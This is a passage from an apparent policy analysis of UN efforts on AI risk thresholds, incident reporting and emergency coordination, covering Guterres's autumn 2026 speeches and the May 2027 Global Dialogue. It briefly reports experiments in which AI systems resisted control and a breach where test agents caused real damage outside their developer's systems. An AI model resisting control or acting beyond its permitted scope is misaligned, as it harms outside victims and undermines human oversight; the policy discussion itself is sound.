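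That last point is the sceptic's strongest, but it does not quite succeed. In 2024 the evidence of AI systems resisting control came mainly from experiments that researchers had designed to provoke it. By September 2026 it included cases of agents causing real damage outside their developer's systems without anyone intending it. A threshold defined by a "prospect" is meant to be sensitive to that sort of change. AI has probably crossed the threshold, if its words are given their plain meaning. A government that disagrees can cite the panel's refusal to estimate the likelihood of a severe loss of control.

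The threshold has probably not yet been crossed on traceability. The victim and the developer did find out whose agents had carried out the attack, though only seven days after it ended, which is uncomfortably long. OpenAI was also testing the agents, not deploying them. The result could have been different with an open-weight model. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that people can download and use such models without the developers seeing anything. If the attacking agents had belonged to an anonymous user with a rented server, perhaps no one would have come forward on 21 July.

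Superintelligence is the hardest of the three to judge, because the advisory body set no test for it. The panel reported in July that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had risen from 19% to 88% in little more than a year. It also described a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. AI has advanced further since. Such results are plausible "signs" of ability beyond that of human experts, at least in some fields, and the threshold requires only signs. But governments have never agreed on a definition of superintelligence, so they can dispute indefinitely whether the threshold has been met.

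The advisory body also wrote that states might need to reconsider if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The breach is some evidence that they have become more serious. On concentration, the panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%, and that companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. A few firms therefore decide what the world's most capable agents may do and how closely to monitor them.

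No one has ruled on any of this, and neither the panel's press release nor its summary of the brief mentions the thresholds. The delay matters because, by the advisory body's estimate of setup times, if governments began building an emergency capacity in January 2027, it would not exist before 2030.

They need not wait that long for everything. In April and June 2025, more than a year before the breach, the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, ran exercises in which participants had to deal with a fast-moving loss of control at an AI company. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. The UN could run the same exercise with officials from twenty countries, also without a treaty, and would learn a good deal about who calls whom in an emergency.

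### What the Secretary-General and others have asked for since

Guterres raised the subject repeatedly in the autumn. At a press conference on 16 September, five days before the brief came out, he listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted a shared understanding of when powerful systems need stronger safeguards. He also warned that voluntary pauses in AI development will not work if they are isolated, impossible to verify and unevenly applied. That suggests a need for verification, one of the harder functions, but he did not propose anyone to do it.

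On 23 September, two days after the brief came out, the Security Council held a meeting on AI and international security. A photograph published with the article by Tucker and colleagues shows Bengio, the panel's co-chair, at the meeting.

Guterres made the most specific request on 23 November in Bridgetown, Barbados, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety. He asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also called for independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and for greater openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another.

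The mention of near misses is an important addition, since the advisory body's 2024 proposal excluded them. The warning signs that OpenAI overlooked were near misses. However, Guterres asked for openness rather than a duty to report, and Xinhua's account does not mention who would receive the information or how soon.

Other participants in Bridgetown wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, and stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks, particularly in the global South. The second request is relevant to emergencies, but it seems to refer to national institutions more than to a joint team. The summit's formal Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the South, so the subject that unites most governments again took priority, even at a meeting about safety.

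The next day Guterres addressed a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the same multilateral framework. He wanted states to use the panel and the Dialogue to build this cooperation. He also spoke at length about AI in war, which neither body may discuss.

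The table compares these requests, as Xinhua reported them, with the three activities in function 6.

| Request | Risk monitoring | Incident reporting | Emergency coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres, 16 September | Agreement on when systems need stronger safeguards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Guterres in Bridgetown, 23 November | Independent evaluation of powerful systems, with oversight | Openness about serious incidents and near misses | Not mentioned |
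| Participants in Bridgetown, 23 November | An initiative to keep advanced models under human control | Not mentioned | Stronger institutions to respond to risks, mainly in the global South |
| Guterres to the Security Council, 24 November | Common baselines and methods to verify risks, with oversight | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Guterres now wants more on monitoring than the light design provides, since a panel that summarises research cannot verify anything. He has asked for less on emergencies than in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that he wanted a capacity to monitor and respond to future risks. He has also not returned to the idea of an agency in these speeches. "Independent oversight" could mean an agency, a committee of experts or a network of national testing institutes, so governments that disagree about an agency may find the phrase useful.

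A year is short but not impossible, as the nuclear notification convention showed, although Chernobyl frightened far more people than a breach at a software company did. The framework would also need either American support or a way to work without it. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to press for it.

### Plans for May 2027

Governments will hold the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next annual report in time to inform that meeting. The panel has also offered to take on new tasks that member states set, so governments could ask it for a regular review of AI incidents, as long as the review used published information.

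In January 2026, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) urged the organisers to treat the first two Dialogues as one process. The months between them could serve to deepen discussion, build on points of agreement and prepare more structured proposals. Incident reporting suits this work because Costa Rica has already proposed it with a deadline, the OECD has categories, and the breach is a well-documented case for testing a draft reporting form. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" in priority areas, and could include a definition of an AI incident among them.

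The timing is reasonably good. The Dialogue comes four months before the General Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact, along with the terms of both bodies, and six months before the deadline Guterres proposed for a framework. A government that wants incident reporting in either text would have to start looking for allies before May.
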